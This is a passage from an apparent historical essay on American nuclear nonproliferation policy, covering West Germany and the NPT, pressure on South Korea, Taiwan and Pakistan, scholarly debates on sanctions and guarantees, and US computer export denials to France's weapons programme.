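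Soviet officials expected the opposite. The diplomat Georgi Kornienko argued that the MLF would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease", because Germans who handled the weapons would want to own them. Other NATO governments also disliked the idea of German participation. Kennedy and Kornienko both wanted to prevent a German bomb, but the MLF had no precedent to show which of them had judged the Germans correctly.

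In December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept the fleet, and the plan faded. American diplomats still hesitated to negotiate a treaty that would rule out any such force, because it might alienate Bonn. This concern for the alliance held back the campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons for about two years.

### Gerzhoy on alliance coercion

An ally's nuclear restraint is commonly explained by reassurance, in which a protector's guarantee replaces the ally's own bomb. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, doubts that a guarantee is enough. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, describes the puzzle behind Gerzhoy's theory, which is that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. They included countries that hosted large numbers of American troops and American nuclear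 weapons, such as South Korea and West Germany.

In Gerzhoy's explanation, a client state next to a powerful enemy has a reason to want its own bomb even if an ally guarantees its protection, because it cannot be certain that a later president will honour the guarantee. To stop the client, the protector threatens to withdraw its forces if the client keeps pursuing the bomb and promises to keep them in place if it stops. The promise is as necessary as the threat, because a client that expected to lose its protection anyway would have a strong reason to build the bomb quickly.

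The threat works when the client depends heavily on the protector. West Germany could not defend itself against the Soviet army, and it would have been exposed during the years it needed to build a bomb. France could act more independently, since West Germany lay between it and most of the Soviet forces. In March 1966 France withdrew from NATO's integrated command, while West Germany was moving closer to the United States and Britain. Badalassi and Gloriant connect this difference to Germany's division and West Germany's lack of its own bomb, which reinforced a sense of existential dependence.

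Gerzhoy's evidence that the threat worked is that in 1963 West Germany disavowed nuclear cooperation with France and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He also cites evidence from 1968, when German leaders were resisting a permanent renunciation of nuclear weapons. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told a visiting German parliamentary leader that a decision to acquire them would "tear apart the alliance" and open "a very difficult period during which you might well be destroyed". Washington paired these warnings with American troops in West Germany and a seat for the country in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allied defence ministers discuss nuclear strategy.

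The documents show that Kennedy and Rostow thought in these terms, but are less conclusive about what changed German minds. Kennedy's "haul out" remark, the most vivid statement of the threat, comes from a British record of a talk with a British minister. That record does not show that the German government heard the threat. Rostow did speak to a German, but he warned about building a bomb, which Bonn was not doing. Bonn signed the NPT only in late 1969, after an election had changed the government. Coercion therefore fits the events of 1963 better than those of 1969.

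Miller finds Gerzhoy's account of the case convincing but asks why Bonn did not foresee American pressure and avoid provoking it. He suggests that the United States had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s. He also thinks the theory is vague about how much reassurance an ally needs. West Germany already had a formal guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American soldiers, and its own troops trained to use American nuclear weapons, yet Johnson's abandonment of the MLF seems to have led it to consider a bomb again. This supports Kennedy's fear about what would happen if the MLF failed, and suggests that Bonn wanted some share in nuclear decisions as well as protection.

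### Why Washington and Moscow worked together

In the autumn of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators made a breakthrough in secret talks on the treaty, surprising Bonn. They needed a ban that would keep nuclear weapons out of German hands but leave NATO's existing arrangements alone. The treaty banned transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out a jointly owned fleet. But American bombs could stay at German bases under American guard, and German pilots could keep training to deliver them, because Washington held that no transfer would take place unless war broke out, and that the treaty would then no longer apply.

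Alberque (2017) concludes from the negotiating record that the two governments cooperated closely in drafting the text so that NATO's arrangements would be compatible with it. Kuentzel (2014), in *Bonn und die Bombe*, treats replacing the MLF with the Nuclear Planning Group as part of the same great-power settlement. West Germany received consultation instead of part-ownership, and Moscow accepted this.

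Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for this cooperation, which the reviews in Maddux summarise. Historians have usually described the NPT either as a cartel that nuclear powers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain that served both sides. Coe and Vaynman combine these views. In their mathematical model, most states comply willingly because they would rather go without the bomb if their neighbours do too. A few would build one anyway, and the willing states would reconsider if nobody stopped them. The superpowers therefore had to police only a small number of countries, which made enforcement feasible.

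Washington and Moscow had two reasons to restrain their allies jointly. They could share the burden, and neither would be exploited by the other. If Washington forced West Germany to abstain while Moscow armed a client of its own, the United States would have angered an ally and fallen behind. Moscow faced the same risk in reverse. Each could safely restrain its friends only if it expected the other to do the same. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and imposed the burden on other states.

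They explain the timing by the superpowers' experience with their own allies. They argue that Washington and Moscow could have promoted such a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. After France became a difficult ally and China became hostile, both superpowers decided that nuclear-armed allies were more trouble than they had supposed.

Leopoldo Nuti disagrees. He argues that for Moscow "the main concern was Germany all along", and that the quarrel with China mattered mostly because it made the Kremlin more anxious to stabilise Europe. On the American side, he gives most weight to the Soviet Union gradually reaching strategic parity, a nuclear force roughly equal to the American one. While the Soviet Union could hardly reach the United States, sharing nuclear weapons with allies was a fairly safe way to strengthen NATO. Once Soviet missiles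 could destroy American cities, any nuclear weapon an ally might fire endangered the United States itself. The crises over Berlin and Cuba convinced both governments that they had to centralise control of their weapons. Nuti sees nonproliferation as partly a product of this wider settlement, not its cause.

Gavin, by contrast, attributes the "dramatic shift" in American priorities in the mid-1960s to several issues, including the Chinese bomb and West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons. Nuti better explains the Soviet side. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said the NPT was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). He thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, while a German one could start a world war. Nuti takes the remark from the historian Balazs Szalontai, who also found that Moscow refrained from criticising India's first nuclear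 test in May 1974. By then the West German parliament had already voted on ratifying the NPT, so Moscow had less reason to worry that Indian defiance would encourage Bonn.

Nuti's use of "parity" is a problem because the Soviet arsenal did not match the American one until the late 1960s, and Kennedy opposed a German bomb well before that. His argument works better if it rests on American vulnerability, which began earlier, rather than on equality in numbers. Coe and Vaynman's model also survives much of his criticism. A Soviet government that cared mainly about Germany would still have needed American help to restrain the Germans, and would have had to offer something in return.

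### What Bonn objected to, and what it got

Many West German politicians thought the agreement sacrificed their country's interests. Kurt Georg Kiesinger, a Christian Democrat who became chancellor in late 1966, complained publicly of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. Adenauer, by then retired, compared the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, the American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister and leader of the Bavarian conservatives, called the treaty a new Versailles.

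American officials understood part of the grievance. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a background paper written for Johnson's visit to Adenauer's funeral in April 1967, traced it to West German reluctance to give up atomic military power forever without some progress towards reunification, which Moscow opposed. The possibility of a German bomb gave West Germany something to bargain with, and the treaty would take that away without giving it anything in return.

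West Germans also objected to the treaty on commercial grounds. Its safeguards would require German reactor builders to admit foreign inspectors, while their American and British competitors would not have to. German industry feared that the inspectors would learn trade secrets and that the nuclear powers could use the treaty as a reason to withhold fuel or equipment. People who disliked the treaty on military grounds could also make this complaint, which was easier to defend abroad than a wish to keep the option of building a bomb.

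Strauß also circulated a note, which he said came from French friends, arguing that the treaty's wording on indirect transfer of control was ambiguous and that Moscow might later use it to attack NATO's nuclear arrangements and push Germany towards neutrality. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's commissioner for disarmament, confirmed that the ambiguity reflected "a quite conscious dissent" between Washington and Moscow. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* documents how these disputes paralysed Kiesinger's coalition. An American diplomat reported in 1967 that not one of the 50 or 60 top politicians and officials in Bonn supported the treaty.

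At the end of August 1968, shortly after Soviet troops crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia, Kiesinger asked his diplomats what would happen if West Germany refused to sign the treaty. Schnippenkötter expected little more than annoyance among American Democrats. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, thought the alliance would be better off if the treaty failed, though he conceded that a failure caused by Germany would severely strain the alliance. Neither man wrote as though American troops would leave. Evidently some senior officials believed they could refuse the treaty without losing American protection, so long as they did not build a bomb.

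Foreign Minister Willy Brandt wanted to sign for a different reason. He told Kiesinger that the credibility of détente, West Germany's effort to improve relations with the Soviet bloc, depended on it. Brandt became chancellor after the September 1969 election, and his government signed on 28 November. The signature helped open the way to a treaty with Moscow in 1970. American pressure had narrowed West Germany's options, but the election result and Brandt's hopes for relations with the East explain why it signed when it did.

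By then the objectors had won real changes. The Wilson Center Digital Archive notes that Washington incorporated West German suggestions into the draft. The main gains concerned safeguards, the length of the commitment and enrichment:

| What worried Bonn | What it obtained |
|---|---|
| Foreign inspectors in German plants | The right to negotiate safeguards jointly with its partners in Euratom, the European atomic energy community, whose own inspectors already checked German plants |
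| Competitors free from inspection | Johnson's offer in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to international inspectors |
| A permanent renunciation | An initial term of 25 years, with a review conference every five |
| Limits on civilian industry | Article IV's right to peaceful nuclear technology, with no ban on enrichment or reprocessing |

When Bonn signed the NPT, it attached a note and a declaration stating its conditions. It postponed ratification until Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency had agreed on how to share inspections. They signed that agreement in 1973, and West Germany ratified the treaty in May 1975.

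West Germany's civilian nuclear industry did not suffer the damage critics had predicted. In March 1970, just over three months after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to develop centrifuges and enrich uranium together. A pilot reprocessing plant opened near Karlsruhe in 1971. In June 1975, weeks after ratifying the treaty, Bonn agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology over American objections. West Germany had given up the bomb but kept the industrial capacity that would have made one possible, and it had become a supplier whose exports worried Washington.

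### Could containment alone explain it?

Containment explains much of this history if it includes holding NATO together and avoiding a war over Germany. Kennedy wrote to Macmillan that a German nuclear capability would "shake NATO to its foundations". Other European governments feared it, and Moscow might have fought to prevent it. On this reading, Washington sided with Moscow against West Germany because a German bomb would have weakened NATO's position against the Soviet Union.

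But Eisenhower was also containing the Soviet Union, and he was willing to accept the German bomb that Kennedy opposed, so containment alone does not explain Kennedy's policy. Nuti can explain the change without a separate strategy of inhibition, because growing American vulnerability made a German bomb more dangerous to the United States than it had been in the 1950s.

Two parts of the record are harder to fit. In the same message to Macmillan, Kennedy opposed helping the French nuclear programme, although France was an ally against Moscow and already had the bomb. He feared that such help would encourage Germany, but he also objected that it would reverse American opposition to "Nth country programs", meaning a bomb in any additional country. His threat against Bonn also put at risk the American troop presence in Europe, the main instrument of containment. Had he carried it out, he would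 have exposed West Germany to Soviet pressure in order to punish it for seeking a weapon against the Soviet Union.

Kennedy may never have expected to do this, and a threat requires little sacrifice until someone tests it. In practice, Washington gave up only a fleet that most of its allies disliked and some German goodwill. It also delayed the treaty until 1966 for Bonn's sake. This is evidence that Washington wanted to stop a German bomb, but weak evidence that it wanted this more than a strong alliance.

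Gavin's preferred motive, freedom of action, applies differently to an ally. West Germany could have limited American freedom by firing first in a crisis and drawing the United States into a nuclear war that Washington had not chosen, even though nobody expected it to aim missiles at the United States. Nuti's point about centralised control concerns the same danger. Containment can therefore explain American policy from Kennedy onwards only if it includes a determination to keep the decision for nuclear war in Washington, which is much of what Gavin means by inhibition.

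## South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan: pressure on dependent states

West Germany never started a weapons programme, so American pressure there was preventive. South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan started programmes while relying on the United States for some mix of troops, arms, loans and reactor fuel. South Korea and Taiwan gave way when Washington threatened to withhold this support, but Pakistan did not.

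### Seoul and the French plant

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea, had reasons to doubt American protection. In 1971 President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in the country, about 20,000 soldiers, and in April 1975 South Vietnam collapsed after years of American support. Park's government secretly began work on a nuclear weapon and arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, dates the first American intelligence on these plans to the autumn of 1974, a few months after India's nuclear test.

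In 1975, two National Security Council aides proposed a fairly gentle approach to Seoul in a *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. The American embassy would ask the South Koreans not to go ahead with their planned reprocessing plant and point out that it could endanger a loan for Kori-2, their second American-built power reactor. The loan was to come from the Export-Import Bank, a government agency that finances American exports. In return, Washington would support South Korean participation in a reprocessing plant that several East Asian countries might one day share.

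South Korea had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975. Lodal and Elliott also gave Kissinger the option of ending the pressure on Seoul and relying on the treaty, international inspections and the suppliers' own controls. Washington kept pressing, which suggests it had little trust in a member's signature once that member had a plant for separating plutonium.

When Seoul refused, State Department officials proposed a blunter message in Kissinger's name. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, they wanted to warn that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, and to confirm that South Korea could not reprocess fuel of American origin. They also planned to ask Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, to make a parallel appeal. The threat to the credits was believable because some members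 of Congress were already uneasy about the loan and Senator Abraham Ribicoff had publicly attacked the French sale.

Richard Sneider, the American ambassador, was reluctant to carry it out. In a cable in the National Security Archive collection, he wrote that pressing further would mean a major confrontation with Park, who had already personally assured the American defence secretary that he would not build a bomb. Sneider preferred to wait for the official reply, which he expected to be negative, and then look for a compromise. But in December 1975 he warned the South Korean government that it was risking American technology and finance and the wider political and security partnership. Seoul dropped the plant in January 1976. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* credits Canadian and French cooperation as well as American pressure.

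The Korean case does not separate inhibition from containment, because someone who cared only about containing communism in Asia would also have had good reasons to stop Park. In another document from the National Security Archive, officials argued that the plant could make it hard to keep up American public support for defending South Korea. Washington also worried that a South Korean bomb would lead Moscow or Beijing to give nuclear weapons to North Korea, as the political scientist Andrew Coe notes in a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*.

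Park suspended the rest of the weapons programme by the end of 1976, but South Korean scientists remained interested in the technology. In 2004 the government admitted that scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling international inspectors.

### Taiwan's reactor

Taiwan began its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Its main asset was a heavy-water research reactor from Canada, the same type that produced the plutonium for India's test. It also built a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976, after press reports that Taiwan was secretly separating plutonium, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised Washington that his government would not reprocess. Inspectors remained suspicious. In 1977 the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing facilities and shut down the reactor while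 the two governments decided the reactor's future, and Taiwan complied.

The work resumed in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, defected to the United States with evidence of the work. American officials then insisted that Taiwan close the reactor permanently, and Taiwan did so that year.

By then Washington had no defence guarantee that it could threaten to cancel, because it had recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taipei a year later. But Taiwan still bought its most important weapons from the United States, and American-designed reactors running on American-supplied fuel produced a large share of its electricity. American pressure therefore worked even after the treaty had ended.

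In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) compares Taiwan with Pakistan to show that sanctions can stop a programme already under way only if the government depends on the United States and has underestimated the chance of being punished. Taiwan met both conditions in 1976. These conditions explain the 1980s less well, because Taiwan had already experienced American pressure and tried again. It may have expected to hide the work, and it might have succeeded without Chang.

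### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

Pakistan started its programme in 1972, after a war with India in which it lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh. Like South Korea, it ordered a reprocessing plant from France. American diplomats prepared talking points, since published by the National Security Archive, in case the French asked how this sale affected Washington's approach to Seoul. They were to reply that the Pakistani sale was also a concern, but that the evidence of a covert Korean programme justified continued strong efforts to cancel the sale to South Korea.

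In 1976 Kissinger offered Pakistan attack aircraft if it gave up the French plant, but it refused. Coe thinks the offer failed because Pakistan expected such rewards whether or not it stopped. France withdrew from the contract in 1978, but by then Pakistan was building centrifuges. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had brought the designs from the Netherlands, where he worked for a contractor to the enrichment partnership formed by West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands in 1970. The CIA and the State Department discovered the centrifuge plant only in 1978, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. Carter's officials pressed Pakistan directly and lobbied allies and China to do the same. They recognised that export controls could not sufficiently disrupt Pakistan's purchases, many of which were parts with ordinary industrial uses.

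In April 1979 Carter cut off aid to Pakistan, as the Symington Amendment of 1976 required when a country imported enrichment technology without accepting inspections of all its nuclear plants. Washington had just lost its main partner on the Soviet Union's southern border in the Iranian revolution, which made Pakistan more valuable, so the decision supports Gavin's argument. But American aid to Pakistan was small, and neither government gave up much.

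Eight months later the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American arms to the Afghan resistance. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to the nuclear programme but that "we will now set that aside for the time being", a remark Hal Brands quotes in Maddux's forum. In 1981 Congress suspended the Symington Amendment for Pakistan for six years. The Congressional Research Service estimates American military and economic aid during the 1980s at about $600 million a year, and concludes that Washington repeatedly put other goals ahead of nonproliferation in Pakistan.

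President Reagan replaced the demand that Pakistan stop its nuclear weapons programme with a set of limits. When General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, visited the White House in December 1982, Reagan told him not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards or reprocess fuel without inspections. The list is in the National Security Archive's documents on the Reagan years. Washington later added a 5 per cent limit on uranium enrichment.

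American officials soon concluded that Zia was not keeping his word. That month, Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. He also feared that Pakistan might pass the technology to "unstable Arab countries". In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that Zia had "lied to us again" about the enrichment limit.

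The aid continued. Burr's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015) shows that officials disagreed about whether to enforce the limits. One official at the arms control agency suspected that the State Department had influenced the trial of a Pakistani accused of nuclear smuggling to avoid upsetting relations with Pakistan. Shultz and others argued that rewards also served nonproliferation. When Pakistan wanted the most advanced radar in the F-16 fighters it was buying, senior CIA officials warned that it would probably share the technology with China. Shultz thought a refusal would make Pakistan less willing to listen on nuclear matters.

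In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H.W. Bush made that certification until 1989, although American officials later acknowledged in interviews that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the limits by then. That November, Glenn (1989) complained in the Senate, in *Nuclear Arms Race in South Asia*, that Pakistan had violated its pledge not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent.

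The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify Pakistan, and the aid stopped. The United States then refused to deliver F-16s that Pakistan had paid for.

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. President Clinton telephoned Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and offered him aid and the undelivered aircraft if Pakistan did not test. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, and Clinton imposed sanctions on both countries.

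The changes in American policy follow the changes in Pakistan's usefulness fairly closely:

| When | Pakistan's value to Washington | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | Moderate and rising after the Iranian revolution | Carter cuts off aid |
| 1981–1989 | Very high during the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan | Congress suspends the cut-off, and large aid follows |
| October 1990 | Low after the Soviet withdrawal | Bush lets the aid lapse |
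| May 1998 | Low | Clinton imposes sanctions after the tests |
| September 2001 | Very high after the attacks of 11 September | George W. Bush lifts the nuclear sanctions |

If inhibition had been only a tool of containment, Washington would have had little reason to cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 or to punish it in 1990, when the Cold War was ending. Gavin is therefore right that inhibition was a separate aim. But he also claims that Washington pursued it whether or not a country was an ally, and Pakistan is strong evidence against this, because Washington enforced its policy when it had little to lose and relaxed it when Pakistan became important. The officials' stated worries also differ from the motive Gavin ranks highest, since Shultz feared what Pakistan might give to others more than any limit on American freedom of action.

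### Whether the pressure ever stopped

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, dispute the common view that Washington did little about the nuclear programs of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. They argue that when it failed to stop these programs, it tried to prevent further steps, such as testing weapons and making them usable. On this reading, the limits Reagan set for Zia continued US nonproliferation policy in a different form, and the fact that Pakistan did not test until 1998 was a partial success.

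Brands, writing in Maddux's forum, finds much to like in this. He says American pressure helped keep South Africa from unveiling its weapons until it decided to dismantle them, and may have helped keep nuclear weapons from coming into the open in the Middle East. He adds that a government often needs several years after its first test before it can deliver a weapon in war, so outsiders still have time to limit the consequences. But he suspects that Rabinowitz and Miller overstate how far Washington kept up its opposition in Pakistan's case, citing Brown's remark.

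Leopoldo Nuti disagrees more sharply. He prefers Rabinowitz's earlier book, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, in which Carter cared a great deal about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Nixon and Reagan were more willing to strike bargains. Nuti thinks the article plays down these differences. In his view, Washington asked friendly states to keep their bombs hidden because it had more urgent business with them, and the understanding that Nixon reached with the Israeli prime minister Golda Meir in 1969 offered a convenient way out. A reviewer of *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* likewise describes deals in which Washington turned a "blind eye" as long as its client did not test.

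Both sides describe the same deals, so the deals alone cannot settle which side is right. It matters more whether Washington punished Pakistan for breaking the terms. Between 1982 and 1989 it did not, even when its own officials were sure that Zia had lied, which favours Nuti. Pakistan did refrain from testing, but it continued to do so for eight years after 1990, when it had no American aid to lose, and then tested within three weeks of India's tests. This suggests that its calculations about India mattered more than its promise to Reagan.

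South Africa is better evidence for Rabinowitz and Miller. In August 1977 Soviet intelligence detected preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert and told Washington. The two superpowers and several European governments protested, and South Africa abandoned the site. Here, too, Moscow and Washington were on the same side, so the United States did not have to choose between its aims.

### Why sanctions look worse than they are

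Sanctions against a nuclear programme already under way succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases, according to figures from Miller's book that Matthew Fuhrmann discusses in Saunders and colleagues. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record is misleading because sanctions have most of their effect as a threat, before anyone imposes them. A government that depends on American trade, aid or protection expects to suffer if it starts a programme, so it does not start one. Governments that go ahead have mostly decided they can bear the punishment. Suppose 20 governments would like a bomb and the threat deters 15 of them. If sanctions then stop one of the remaining five, the success rate of imposed sanctions is 20 per cent, although American policy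 has stopped 16 of the 20.

Miller tests this on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He dates the credible threat to the late 1970s, by which time Congress had written it into law. He finds that dependence on the United States discouraged new programmes more strongly after that date than before, and that this effect largely explains why fewer countries have sought the bomb since. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but after 1980 only Iran and Iraq did, neither of which depended much on the United States. Syria, which built a secret reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, falls after his sample ends but fits the pattern, since it was not an American client.

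The theory also accounts for South Korea and Taiwan, where sanctions or the threat of them stopped existing programmes. Both governments had less reason to expect punishment because they began their programmes before the laws of the 1970s. However, South Korea cancelled its French plant in January 1976, several months before Congress passed the Symington Amendment. Threats from the executive branch could evidently work on a dependent state without such a law, so the date when the threat became credible is less clear than Miller's argument requires.

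Another problem with Miller's timing is that other measures against proliferation began around then. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s. Fuhrmann notes that Miller's result survives when he takes account of which states had joined the treaty. But the treaty may also have changed the behaviour of all states, members or not, and it began so close to 1976 that statistics can hardly separate its effect from the one Miller describes. Julia Macdonald makes the same point about the exporters' controls. With only about a dozen new programmes in the whole period, coding a few cases differently could change the result a good deal.

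Another problem is that Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops on a country's soil. Troops give Washington something to withdraw, but they also make the host safer and reduce its need for a bomb. Miller's comparison over time helps with this problem, since American troops were already in South Korea before the threat became credible. But it does not rule out that allies also trusted American protection more in the 1980s than in the years after Vietnam.

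### Whether guarantees reduce the demand for a bomb

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combine a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They conclude that security guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

South Korea is a useful case because the American commitment changed while the enemy stayed the same. Interest in a bomb grew after Nixon's troop withdrawal and faded in the early 1980s, when Reagan confirmed that the remaining troops would stay. But Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power after Park's assassination in 1979, also needed American recognition for his new government, which gave him a reason to please Washington besides the protection of its troops.

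Other evidence makes guarantees look less effective. Ladha (*In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, 2017) accepts that they have usually worked but studies three exceptions, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which each moved some way towards a weapon while under American protection. The 12 of 27 American clients that Gerzhoy's theory was meant to explain also suggest that guarantees were not always enough.

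These findings can all be true. Washington gives guarantees mostly to countries with dangerous neighbours, which are also the countries most likely to want a bomb. Twelve of 27 might be a low number for such a group, and it could have been higher without protection. Guarantees could also look more effective than they are if Washington reserves them for governments that have already agreed not to build a bomb. A statistical study has to allow for both possibilities, and no one can observe what South Korea would have done in the 1970s without American troops.

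### Where American policy stands in 2025–26

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out that Washington had not had to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons since the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. Miller would read this as a sign that the threat of sanctions still works, but the threat may also be losing force because Washington has not carried it out for a quarter century. Miller (2019) worried about whether sanctions would remain useful. He recommended that Washington lift them promptly when a government makes a deal, and give nonproliferation priority over its other disputes with that government.

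More recently, some Americans have changed their views on whether allies should have nuclear weapons. According to Dalton (2026), officials, politicians and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing the merits of "friendly" proliferation and whether it would be so bad if a particular ally had the bomb. Dalton considers the American record of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons a considerable achievement. Heinrichs, of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, also thinks the old policy may be at risk and stresses South Korean doubts about American protection.

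South Korea is the clearest case. Under its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States, it needs American consent to enrich American-supplied uranium or reprocess fuel from its reactors, and it has long wanted to do both. It also wants nuclear-powered submarines, which can stay submerged far longer than its diesel boats. In January 2025 the US Department of Energy put South Korea on its list of "sensitive" countries, whose citizens face extra checks before working with American laboratories. Ten months later, after President Trump met President Lee Jae-myung, the two governments published a joint fact sheet in which the United States approved the submarines and supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

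This is a large change from 1975, when Washington threatened South Korea's reactor loan to stop a single small reprocessing plant, but it does not amount to accepting a South Korean bomb. The fact sheet limits enrichment and reprocessing to peaceful uses and keeps both subject to the existing agreement and American law. Submarines are harder to supervise because the standard safeguards agreement lets a state remove nuclear material from inspection while using it for non-explosive military purposes, such as naval propulsion.

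South Korea also has more to bargain with than it did under Park, who depended on American loans to build his reactors. In the same fact sheet, it committed to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion for shipbuilding, an industry in which American yards have fallen far behind.

Coercing South Korea would also be awkward now because it is a democracy, whereas Park was a dictator. *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025), which applies this point to current tensions between Washington and Seoul, argues that liberal states regard threats and sanctions among themselves as illegitimate. A liberal state that coerces another therefore undermines its claim to lead the rest, and may prompt the target and other allies to hedge against it. This argument may exaggerate the effect of shared principles, since Washington has recently imposed steep tariffs on most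 of its democratic allies, but it identifies a risk that American officials did not have to consider in Park's case.

Washington has also been flexible with Saudi Arabia, which has long refused to renounce enrichment. In November 2025 it declared that the two governments had finished negotiating a civilian nuclear agreement. But in June 2025 it bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in Iran, an enemy that had enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

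## France and India: computers denied to nuclear programmes

Washington also tried to slow nuclear programmes by refusing to sell computers. Bomb designers need to calculate how the core behaves during the few millionths of a second when explosives crush it and a chain reaction begins. A faster computer lets them compare more designs before testing one. France had already tested a bomb when the United States refused to sell it a large computer in the 1960s, and India had tested one before it asked for a Cray supercomputer in the 1980s. Both countries then funded programmes to develop their own computers, which makes these cases the closest precedents for American controls on AI chips.

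### The directive of April 1964

France first tested a bomb in February 1960. Its scientists did some of the calculations on early computers from the French firm Bull, according to *20 ans programme simulation* (2018), published by the French atomic energy commission (CEA). The United States was already withholding missile technology. In 1958–59 it had refused to transfer an inertial guidance system, which steers a missile without outside signals (Mounier-Kuhn, *Les supercalculateurs*, 2013). In August 1963 Kennedy made any American assistance conditional on France aligning its nuclear policy with American law and integrating its forces into NATO.

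Johnson's government turned this position into an order in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), or NSAM 294. In it, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the departments that controlled exports to block anything likely to help France build nuclear warheads or the means to deliver them. The ban covered equipment, information, joint research and dealings between private companies, including those through third parties. It applied to assistance that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French programme, or that would identify the United States as a major supplier.

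Bundy made an exception for nuclear forces assigned to NATO, aimed according to NATO plans and used only for the alliance's defence unless supreme national interests were at stake. Britain had accepted similar terms for its Polaris missiles in 1962. Washington therefore objected less to the French bomb than to French control over it. This supports Gavin's argument about freedom of action, as the West German case does.

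In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk told Bundy how he thought the order should apply to some pending French purchases, which the Atomic Energy Commission had raised in November 1964. He wanted to approve 63 kilograms of enriched uranium, which France had requested under a 1959 agreement, because the amount mattered little to the French programme and a refusal would look like breaking a promise. Two computer sales were harder to decide because no agreement between the governments covered them. He thought the issue was largely whether the "inhibiting effect on the French program" would justify interfering with private trade, and he put off making a recommendation.

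### Which machines, and when

The most important computer refused was the CDC 6600, which the Control Data Corporation of Minnesota released in 1964. It was about three times as fast as the IBM Stretch, previously the world's fastest computer. The French weapons laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, already had a Stretch.

| Machine | User in France | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Stretch | Weapons laboratory at Limeil | In use by 1965 |
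| CDC 6600 | CEA | Washington refuses a licence in May 1965 or May 1966; the CEA's civilian side acquires one in October 1967 |
| IBM 360/91 | CEA's civilian side | Acquired in 1968 |
| An IBM computer | CEA, for weapons work | Washington advises IBM in 1974 not to pursue the sale |
| CDC 7600 | CEA's weapons division | Control Data applies for a licence in July 1975; the request is still undecided in May 1976 |

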